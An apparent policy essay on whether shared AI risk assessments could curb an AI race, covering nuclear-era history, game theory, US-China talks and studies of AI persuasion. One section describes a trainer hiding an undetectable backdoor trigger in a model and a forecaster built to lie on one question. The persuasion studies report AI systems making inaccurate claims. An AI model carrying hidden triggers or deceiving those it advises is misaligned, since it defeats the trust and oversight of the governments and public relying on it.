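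Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from 2023, the company said it wanted to study safety on the most capable models because some dangers might appear only in them. It had trained an early version of Claude in 2022 but initially held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March. Within a few years Anthropic was one of OpenAI's closest competitors.

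The founders were concerned about danger, but they also expected great benefits from AI, and building it offered scientific prestige and, later, a great deal of money. No one can know how fast Google and others would have moved without them. But the founders already believed that advanced AI could be dangerous. Because they also believed that others would build it regardless, they saw the danger as a reason to take part rather than hold back. If an AI adviser had told Altman in 2015 that the risk was twice as high as he thought, he might have concluded that it was even more important for the right people to be first.

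### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed well on tests of mathematics and reasoning, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on needed only about $5.6 million of computing. On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

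Trump said DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. Altman praised DeepSeek's model, promised much better ones, and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This is a direct example of a developer hurrying because of news about a rival, though nobody outside the company can tell how much earlier the releases came.

The effect on spending is harder to see. Investors had feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, but in early February 2025 Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion that year, and Amazon about $100 billion, largely on AI. Companies plan data centres long before they announce them, so DeepSeek probably didn't cause these plans, but it didn't lead the companies to cancel them either.

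Policy changed less clearly than the speeches did. In April the US government began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. DeepSeek had strengthened the case for stricter controls, but officials had been considering them before R1 appeared. In July the government agreed to let the sales resume.

Within days, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* offered a more careful analysis, arguing that DeepSeek had not made a dramatic leap. The $5.6 million figure left out the company's earlier research and most of the cost of its chips, the model underneath R1 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older, and the fall in cost was about in line with the existing trend. If mistaken analysis had been the main cause of the alarm, this paper should have calmed it. But Amodei used the analysis to argue for tighter limits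 on selling chips to China, so that the United States and its allies could keep their lead.

### Danger, prize and rival

| Case | What mainly moved people to act | How accurate was it? | What happened when they learned more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | A rival might get there first | Reasonable in 1939, but out of date by mid-1942 | One scientist left |
| Missile gap | A rival was thought to be ahead | Badly wrong | The build-up continued |
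| Hydrogen bomb | A rival had caught up on the atomic bomb and might go further | Broadly right, but the Soviets were not ahead | Both countries built it |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | The danger, together with a belief that others would build AI anyway | Still unknown | Both companies kept competing |
| DeepSeek | A rival was closer than expected | Right about the model, misleading about its cost | Leading companies kept investing |

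News about a rival was the main influence in four of the five cases. People worried less about failing to get a weapon than about an enemy being the only one to have it. Information about danger moved the General Advisory Committee towards restraint, because it thought the United States would be safe enough without the hydrogen bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. The founders of OpenAI responded to such information by building AI, because they thought that staying out would leave its future to Google.

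Bad analysis is therefore a good explanation for the missile gap and a partial one for the race against a German bomb. Even in these cases, accurate information arrived after laboratories, budgets and careers already depended on the race. It might have had more effect if the people who started these projects had agreed at the outset on what would end them. For example, the case for the atomic bomb rested on the threat of a German one, so Roosevelt could have ordered regular reviews of the German programme and shared the results with the scientists. More of them might then have left when Rotblat did, although the war with Japan would have given others a reason to stay.

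## Risk assessments that rivals both trust

In the nuclear cases, each government relied on its own intelligence and experts to judge its rival, and could only guess what the other side's experts had concluded. Governments with separate AI advisers would be in much the same position. A single assessment that both governments trusted could help more, because each would also know what the other had read.

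### How belief in the danger changes the game

Carlsmith's extinction risks were 50% if a country rushed alone, 60% if its rival won and 10% if neither rushed. Whether the country should hold back also depends on how much it would value the world that followed if humanity survived. Suppose, for illustration, that it values a world order it leads at 1, a shared order at 0.75, an order its rival leads at 0.5, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first.

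Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The second column of the table gives all four values, and the third gives them with the three risks changed to 10%, 12% and 2%.

| What happens | Value if the danger is high | Value if the danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.675 | 0.735 |
| The country rushes alone | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The rival rushes alone | 0.20 | 0.44 |
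| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.67 |

When the danger is low, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing pays whatever the rival does (0.90 against 0.735, or 0.67 against 0.44). When the danger is high, they are in a stag hunt. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when:

0.675*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0.5*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above about 46%. So belief in the danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, provided both countries believe in it.

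A joint assessment could also correct a mistake. If both countries use Carlsmith's figures, each thinks its own superintelligence would be safer than its rival's, and at least one must be wrong. Suppose a joint study finds that the risk is 55% whichever country rushes. Rushing alone is then worth 0.45, letting the rival win is worth 0.225, and a race is worth about 0.34. Restraint is now the better choice when *p* is above 33%, so each country could hold back even if it thought its rival was somewhat more likely to rush than to wait.

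### Why it is not enough that both sides know

Suppose each government's adviser has convinced it that the danger is high, but each government sees only a 40% chance that its rival is convinced. An unconvinced rival will rush, so each government puts the chance that its rival holds back at 40% at most. That is below the 46% threshold, so both governments rush even though both understand the danger.

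If they receive a joint report, each might become 90% sure that the other is convinced. Holding back is then the better choice for each if it also expects a convinced rival to hold back at least 51% of the time, since 51% of 90% is about 46%. The report makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because each is still better off rushing if it expects the other to rush.

Knowing that the other side is convinced may not be enough either. If A knows that B is convinced but suspects that B still has doubts about A, A has to worry that B will rush as a precaution. Common knowledge removes these worries because both sides are convinced, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

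The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how hard the problem can be to solve in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). This version uses the high-danger figures above, except that each country now values a world led by its rival at only 0.25. Each will then hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to do the same. High danger is unusual, and only A can observe it. If A observes it, the two countries' computers automatically exchange messages. A's computer alerts B's, B's confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 5% chance of getting lost. The exchange ends when one is lost, and both countries then choose whether to hold back.

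1. If the danger is low, A rushes.
2. If B receives nothing, the danger is probably low, so B rushes.
3. If A has sent a message and received no reply, either the message got lost (5%) or it arrived and the reply got lost (95% of 5%, or 4.75%). A therefore gives only a 49% chance that B received the message, which is below 53%, so A rushes.
4. If B has replied and received nothing more, it gives only a 49% chance that its reply arrived. If the reply got lost, A is in the position just described and will rush, so B rushes too.

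The same reasoning applies to every later message, so the countries rush even after a hundred confirmations. Real people would probably not follow the logic that far. In their textbook *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), Martin Osborne and Rubinstein found it hard to imagine a player who saw 17 messages on the screen and still refused to take the risk. The result also depends on how much the countries fear losing. If each country values its rival's order at 0.5, as before, it needs only 46% confidence, so the 49% in step 3 is enough and restraint remains possible.

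Governments don't need perfect common knowledge. In *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) studied a weaker condition, in which each side is fairly confident of a fact, fairly confident that the other side is fairly confident of it, and so on at every level. The game above doesn't meet this condition because the last sender is never confident that its message arrived. A joint report can meet it at once if two leaders receive the report in the same room, since each sees the other receive it. Identical reports delivered in secret can't, because neither leader sees the other receive one.

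### What Aumann's theorem promises

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that rational people with the same starting assumptions can't have a lasting disagreement, which might seem to make a joint assessment unnecessary. If A estimates a risk at 10% and B at 40%, each should treat the other's estimate as a sign of unseen evidence and adjust until they agree. Scott Aaronson later showed that such people can get close to agreement in a fairly short conversation, however much each of them knows, so two AI analysts could do this in an afternoon.

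But the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree on the right answer. Suppose a referee tosses two coins and shows one to Anne and the other to Bob. Each gives a 50% chance that the coins match, and this is common knowledge. They agree, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they had seen. Two governments could similarly agree on a 10% risk while the evidence that would settle the question was split between their laboratories, so they need to share evidence as well as conclusions.

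The assumption about starting points matters even more. Suppose an American official starts at 2% and a Chinese official at 20%, and both receive the same warning from an adviser who is right nine times in ten. The American moves to about 16% and the Chinese official to about 69%. Neither has made a mistake, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree.

The theorem also assumes that both people report their estimates honestly, but a government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The theorem applies only to beliefs, so two governments that agreed on every risk could still disagree about how bad a world led by the other would be.

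AI analysts could fit the theorem's conditions better than officials do, because their designers could write down the analysts' starting assumptions. The two governments could negotiate over those assumptions and, if they failed to agree, run the analysis once with each side's assumptions. They would then at least know how much of their disagreement came from the assumptions.

### Who builds the assessor

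In Goldhaber's scenario, each government has its own AI adviser and knows that the others are considering much the same strategic advice. This lowers the risk that a government misreads the situation and causes a catastrophe. The advisers also recommend hardware and institutions that would let countries check whether others are keeping their promises. For a joint assessment, someone would have to build a single system that both governments consult instead of separate advisers.

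Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with strong general track records could align the expectations of different parties. The two governments could score a forecaster on hundreds of questions about trade, elections and new AI models. The scores would measure its skill, but they wouldn't show whether it was built to favor one side, because a government that built it could make it dishonest on just one question.

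The other government might never find the flaw. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone who trains a model can hide a trigger that changes its answers, and that no practical amount of testing will reveal the trigger. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector with full access to the finished model can't find it. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

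Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem. To confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal design secrets. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists worked together on a detector that takes the full measurement but shows only a green or a red light. The warhead's owner worries that the detector will reveal the secrets, and the inspector worries that it will always show green. One solution is for the owner to make ten copies from a design both sides have approved. The inspector picks one to use and takes the others apart. If the owner rigged a single copy, there would be a 90% chance that the inspector dismantled it.

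Both sides can easily confirm that two copies of an AI model are identical, but taking the model apart doesn't show what it will do. So the governments would probably have to supervise its training together, agree on the data, and keep records that either could check by repeating parts of the work. That would teach each side something about how the other trains models. Using an older model that anyone can download would reveal less, but its developer might have planted something in it.

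More simply, each government could build its own AI analyst, give both analysts the same evidence, and question the other side's analyst. Neither government would have to trust a machine it didn't control. The governments could jointly publish any conclusions the analysts shared, and people could look for the assumption behind each disagreement. Analysts trained on the same text could make the same mistakes, but their agreement would mainly serve to show each government what the other believed.

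### What it may see

An assessor that read only published research would know little about unreleased models, which may be the dangerous ones. Carlsmith explains why it is difficult to give the assessor more information. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a neutral regulator and expect the regulator to keep them from competitors. An international body would employ people from both rival countries, or people who might secretly work for one of them, so the leading country would assume that anything it showed the body would reach its rival.

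A leak from the assessor could also shorten a slowdown. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. If the assessor leaked methods worth a year of progress, the project with a tenth would need only about 15 months. Progress might be slower during a pause, because fewer people would be working on it.

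Forethought proposes AI arms inspectors that governments could trust not to leak because, unlike human inspectors, they can be deleted after answering an agreed question. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives private information from several parties, releases only the kind of output they agreed on, and keeps no record afterwards. The parties would have to trust the chips it ran on, which is hard if one of them made the chips.

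Even a perfect inspector reveals information through its answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the governments would have to limit the questions as well as the output. A single answer, such as whether the rival can now automate most AI research, could set off the kind of closer race identified as a danger in earlier models. The inspector can also examine only what its host gives it, so a country could submit its second-best model and keep its best one at an undisclosed site.

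The same technique could help with bargaining. Suppose one government would accept a pause of up to nine months and the other wants at least six, but neither will admit this for fear of getting a worse deal. A confidential AI negotiator could hear both limits and propose seven and a half months. Forethought hopes such tools would help rival countries find alternatives to racing that both prefer. However, each government could still lie to the negotiator to get a better deal, and a cleverer negotiator wouldn't remove that incentive. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a buyer and a seller each hide how much they value something, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without money from outside.

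Governments could also make bargains that harm everyone else. In a Forethought podcast, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss whether coordination tools are more likely to produce healthy cooperation or collusion. A joint assessor that answered only to two governments would need some outside scrutiny.

### When one side dislikes the answer

A government can reject a joint finding, stop supplying data or publicly accuse the other side of rigging the AI. These reactions are less likely if the governments agree in advance on the questions, the form of the answers, a way to record dissent and a date for the next revision. They could also agree beforehand on what they would do at different levels of risk, although each would be tempted to dispute the risk estimate once it knew the consequences.

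A government will sometimes have good reason to dislike a risk assessment's conclusion. For example, a finding that both countries should stop where they are favours the one that is ahead. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain that might offset this advantage, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so the bargain is self-enforcing and doesn't require perfect monitoring. But when winning the race is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

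### The Geneva conference of experts

The United States and the Soviet Union tried a joint technical assessment in 1958. Radioactive fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular around the world. The Soviet Union wanted a ban, but the Eisenhower administration doubted that anyone could detect cheating. The two governments agreed that scientists should study that question before negotiations began.

Experts from four western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Tests in the air and under water were fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, because they look much like earthquakes on a seismograph. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it outwards in some directions and pulls it inwards in others. Analysts can therefore tell the two apart if seismographs all around the event record the first movement clearly.

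The experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. They thought it had a good chance of detecting explosions as small as one to five kilotons. It would leave 20 to 100 earthquakes a year equivalent to five kilotons or more unidentified, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Jacobson and Stein's history of the talks, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), describes how the experts reached these recommendations by bargaining as well as calculation.

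The experts' work had impressive results at first. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. The talks opened on 31 October. After two more Soviet tests, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested again until September 1961.

But the findings on underground tests relied heavily on one explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada in 1957. Several more American tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than expected. The first movement was harder to see, and there were more earthquakes as strong as a given explosion than the experts had thought. American scientists now believed that the network would perform as the experts had promised only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five.

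American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959. Soviet delegates treated the joint report as settled and suspected the Americans of looking for a way out. The RAND physicist Albert Latter later calculated that a country could muffle an explosion up to about 300-fold by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The two sides' scientists agreed in 1959 on how to detect tests at high altitude, but their meeting on underground tests late that year ended with separate statements.

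The Soviet suspicion was understandable, because opponents of a ban had encouraged the research on muffling, but that didn't make the research wrong. In a 1966 American test in Mississippi, a cavity reduced the signal about 70-fold, less than Latter's maximum but still a great deal.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The joint assessment had helped to start talks and a pause in testing of almost three years, but it was not set up to handle unfavourable findings. No standing group existed to revise it, and any revision looked like a political manoeuvre. From 1976 a permanent group of scientists from many countries worked on seismic monitoring in Geneva and helped prepare the network for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has still not entered into force. An AI assessment would need revising far more often,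 since a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### Panels that many governments share

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, regularly revises its reports. Hundreds of scientists review published research over several years, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. The process is slow, but afterward governments find it difficult to deny that they accepted the findings. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters have approved summaries that link warming to fossil fuels.

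Governments have found ways to weaken findings they disliked. A 2014 report included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, but delegates removed them from its summary. In 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" a report on 1.5°C of warming. The panel has probably done much to create common knowledge about climate change, yet global emissions are far higher than in 1988. Cutting them is expensive for each country, and most of the benefit goes to others, so the situation still resembles a prisoner's dilemma. This is a warning for AI, because a shared belief in the danger helps most if it makes each side want to hold back when the other does.

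The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but doesn't recommend policies. It reports that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. New editions come out about once a year, with shorter updates in between, so it can include new evidence much sooner than the climate panel's reports can.

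China backed the report, but Bengio confirmed to Time that the United States, which had supported the first edition in 2025, did not support this one. The report relies mainly on published evidence and on what companies choose to disclose. It can give both governments a common vocabulary and list of dangers, but neither can learn from it how dangerous the other's unreleased models are. It also doesn't give a single risk estimate that both governments could use in a calculation like the one above.

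### The talks between the United States and China

The US and China began a separate dialogue on AI in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session, which took place during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). According to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent said he wanted to discuss protocols that would help the two sides agree on the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. A joint assessment would have a similar purpose.

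Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The governments also prefer different forums. China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

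Before that summit, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If both countries ran the same tests, each could interpret the other's results, and they would have some of the shared evidence that a joint assessment needs. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the US-China AI dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

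Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader and vaguer account from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

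An unwritten agreement that one side describes in a television interview creates little common knowledge. Each leader knows what he said, but officials, generals and companies in the two countries have read different accounts of the agreement. They could easily disagree later about what counts as a major military action.

The United States and China kept competing over AI during the talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent called the American laboratories' lead a shield against foreign AI and said there was "no turning back", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). A government with this view might welcome a joint finding about terrorists or runaway agents, but it would be much less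 likely to accept a finding that both countries should slow down.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither government appears to have published any results by early December. Trump and Xi were then days away from their fourth meeting of the year. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes growing contact between the two armed forces, including talks in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters. The two forces' memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. A joint assessment of advanced AI would require both governments to share far more sensitive information than these military contacts do.

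## Advising leaders or informing the public

The talks between the United States and China involve a small number of officials. Most proposed AI advisers would serve similar people, such as ministers, security officials and the heads of AI companies. AI tools could instead help millions of people judge the danger for themselves, and those people could then press their leaders to slow AI down.

### Advice for the few who decide

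Advice to leaders can take effect quickly. Anthropic postponed training its next model without holding a public debate, and a president can issue an order the day they receive advice. If an intelligence explosion took only months, most elections would come too late to affect it. A leader's adviser could also study unreleased models, security breaches and intelligence about rivals, which the public doesn't see.

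If a government classified its AI adviser's analysis, the same secrecy would keep outsiders from challenging bad advice, just as it kept them from challenging the missile gap estimates. Agencies and companies that gain from a race would supply much of the adviser's evidence. A security official whose job is to keep the country ahead will probably ask how to win the race, not whether to take part, and a loyal adviser would answer the question it was asked.

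Even excellent advice could do harm if only a few people had it. A government that could predict its opponents' moves far better than they could predict its own would have an advantage in every election and negotiation, including those unrelated to AI. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden adds that people who delegate their thinking to AI have less incentive to reason well themselves, because their power no longer depends on it.

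Some leaders already consult AI systems. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026. None of these examples shows that AI advice changes important decisions.

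Research on how officials use evidence gives some reason to doubt that better advice would lead governments to slow AI down. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the new versions after only 27% of the trials. The strength of the evidence made little difference, and the best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending that kind of message. But when Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told Brazilian mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers, their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to use them (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). Such messages are cheap and uncontroversial, so officials would probably act less readily on advice to slow AI down than they did in either study.

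American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020 but never made its forecasts a routine part of their reports. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that officials changed their minds more when a study's results were better than they had expected than when the results were worse. If this carries over to AI, a minister would respond more to a reassuring risk assessment than to an equally well-supported warning.

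### How a hidden view becomes public

Goldhaber imagines a future where nearly everyone has a trustworthy AI adviser and the public could bring about restraint. Many people learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and realise that others are learning the same thing. This common knowledge sets off a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their views to themselves start to express them. Goldhaber thinks this outpouring would be stronger than a poll or petition and would stop the AI race.

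The economist Timur Kuran studied such cascades in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People often hide an opinion because they fear ridicule or the loss of a job. Each person's silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is, which gives others a reason to stay silent. Kuran used this to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so suddenly and unexpectedly in 1989.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one person. Suppose ten AI researchers all privately want a slowdown, and each will sign an open letter once a certain number of people have signed it:

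| Situation | Signatures each researcher waits for | How many sign |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread caution | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| The second researcher is slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| All learn that the others privately agree, so each who was waiting needs one signature fewer | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

In the first row, one signature leads to a second, which leads to a third, and so on. In the second row, the first researcher signs and everyone else waits, although this group differs from the first by only one person's threshold. An outsider who saw the single signature would think hardly anyone wanted a slowdown. In the third row, trusted information about what the others think restarts the cascade.

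One fake signature would also have restarted the cascade, because the two researchers waiting for two signatures would then have signed. Someone with a network of AI-run accounts could therefore start a cascade by pretending that a view was popular, without any evidence that it was correct. Goldhaber's scenario depends on advisers that report honestly on both the danger and what other people think.

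### What the public already thinks

Polls have found that most American voters want AI to be developed more slowly or carefully. In August 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a poll the next month, 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. A think tank that works on AI policy commissioned both polls, but later surveys by news organisations found similar views. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid progress meant to keep the country ahead of rivals like China.

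The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the results of an October survey:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| Who thinks it is too fast? | About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans |
| How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | Extremely or very important to about 8 in 10 |
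| How important is it that the government promotes competition with China? | Extremely or very important to slightly under half |

So a majority has favored slowing down for more than three years, while AI has advanced faster than ever. That is a serious problem for trying to slow AI by informing the public, because politicians would learn nothing new from another poll showing the same majority. Many of these people probably don't care enough about the issue to change their vote. They also disagree about who should act. Voters in the Fox News poll split almost evenly over whether the technology industry, state governments or Congress would be the best regulator.

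CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down, not stop it, and that most also think the United States must develop it faster than China does. The United States can do both only if China slows down too. Americans may therefore support an agreement with China much more strongly than a pause by the United States alone.

A preference cascade is more likely among people who have something to lose by speaking, such as employees of AI companies, their executives and politicians who depend on their donations. In September 2026, the heads of several rival companies endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within days of his making it. That resembles a cascade, though none of them had to give up much by agreeing.

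### What a conversation with AI can change

AI tools could still make the public's views better informed or more strongly held. Researchers have tested how much AI systems change people's opinions, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation in which an AI system argued for it, which lasted about nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, agreement rose 9.4 points more on a 100-point scale than in a control group. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points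 more persuasion.

The claims became less accurate as the systems became more persuasive. In the average condition, a system made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. The most persuasive combination of methods would have moved people 15.9 points and made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which about 30%, or six to seven, would have been inaccurate. The false claims may not be why people were persuaded, since a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive. They seem to accompany a large number of claims.

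Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive AI and people are. They recruited members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Who tried to persuade | Average shift in opinion, in points |
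|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came from how fast it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 90 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The people it spoke to could barely tell when it was making things up, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether they felt their partner had lied.

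When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with an AI adviser is therefore unlikely to create lasting political pressure. A system that people consult every week might, but weekly use would also give its developer repeated chances to influence them. Hackenburg and his co-authors warn that developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

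### Whether truth has an advantage

Informing the public would be safer if AI systems could persuade people of true things more easily than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system then argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the system argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Participants also rated the system that argued for the theory as more informative.

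The standard version of GPT-4o was about as good at misleading people. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. Corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

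So truth has an advantage if the developer makes the model favor it. Informing the public therefore depends on the same few companies as advising leaders does, unless outsiders can check what the companies' models tell people. But predictions about AI would be much harder for outsiders to check than conspiracy theories.

AI is also less persuasive when people suspect it of political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Warning participants beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the correction 28% weaker. Those participants argued back more rather than withdrawing from the conversation. Most of the correction's effect remained, so politicians who attacked AI advisers as partisan would reduce their influence without eliminating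 it. The warning also reduced support for politicians who use AI to gather information on policy, so partisan distrust could make AI less effective both at advising leaders and at informing the public.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that, in an experiment with 1,968 people, conversations with GPT-4 could make participants less certain of their political views but not more certain. This might reduce polarisation. But public pressure usually comes from people with firm opinions, so a less certain public might not demand anything.

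Most people don't use AI to debate politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking for information, writing and handling documents made up 89.5% of users' requests in political conversations. But these uses may still shift people's opinions. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events influenced readers' political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade.

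The closest evidence on AI risk itself involves a human speaker rather than an AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their views most. A starting median of 50% is very unusual, and the survey can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate or how long they lasted.

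### Helping groups find common ground

AI can also help people talk to one another. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with the "Habermas Machine", which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
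2. One language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and the group votes again.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised drafts gave minority views somewhat more weight.

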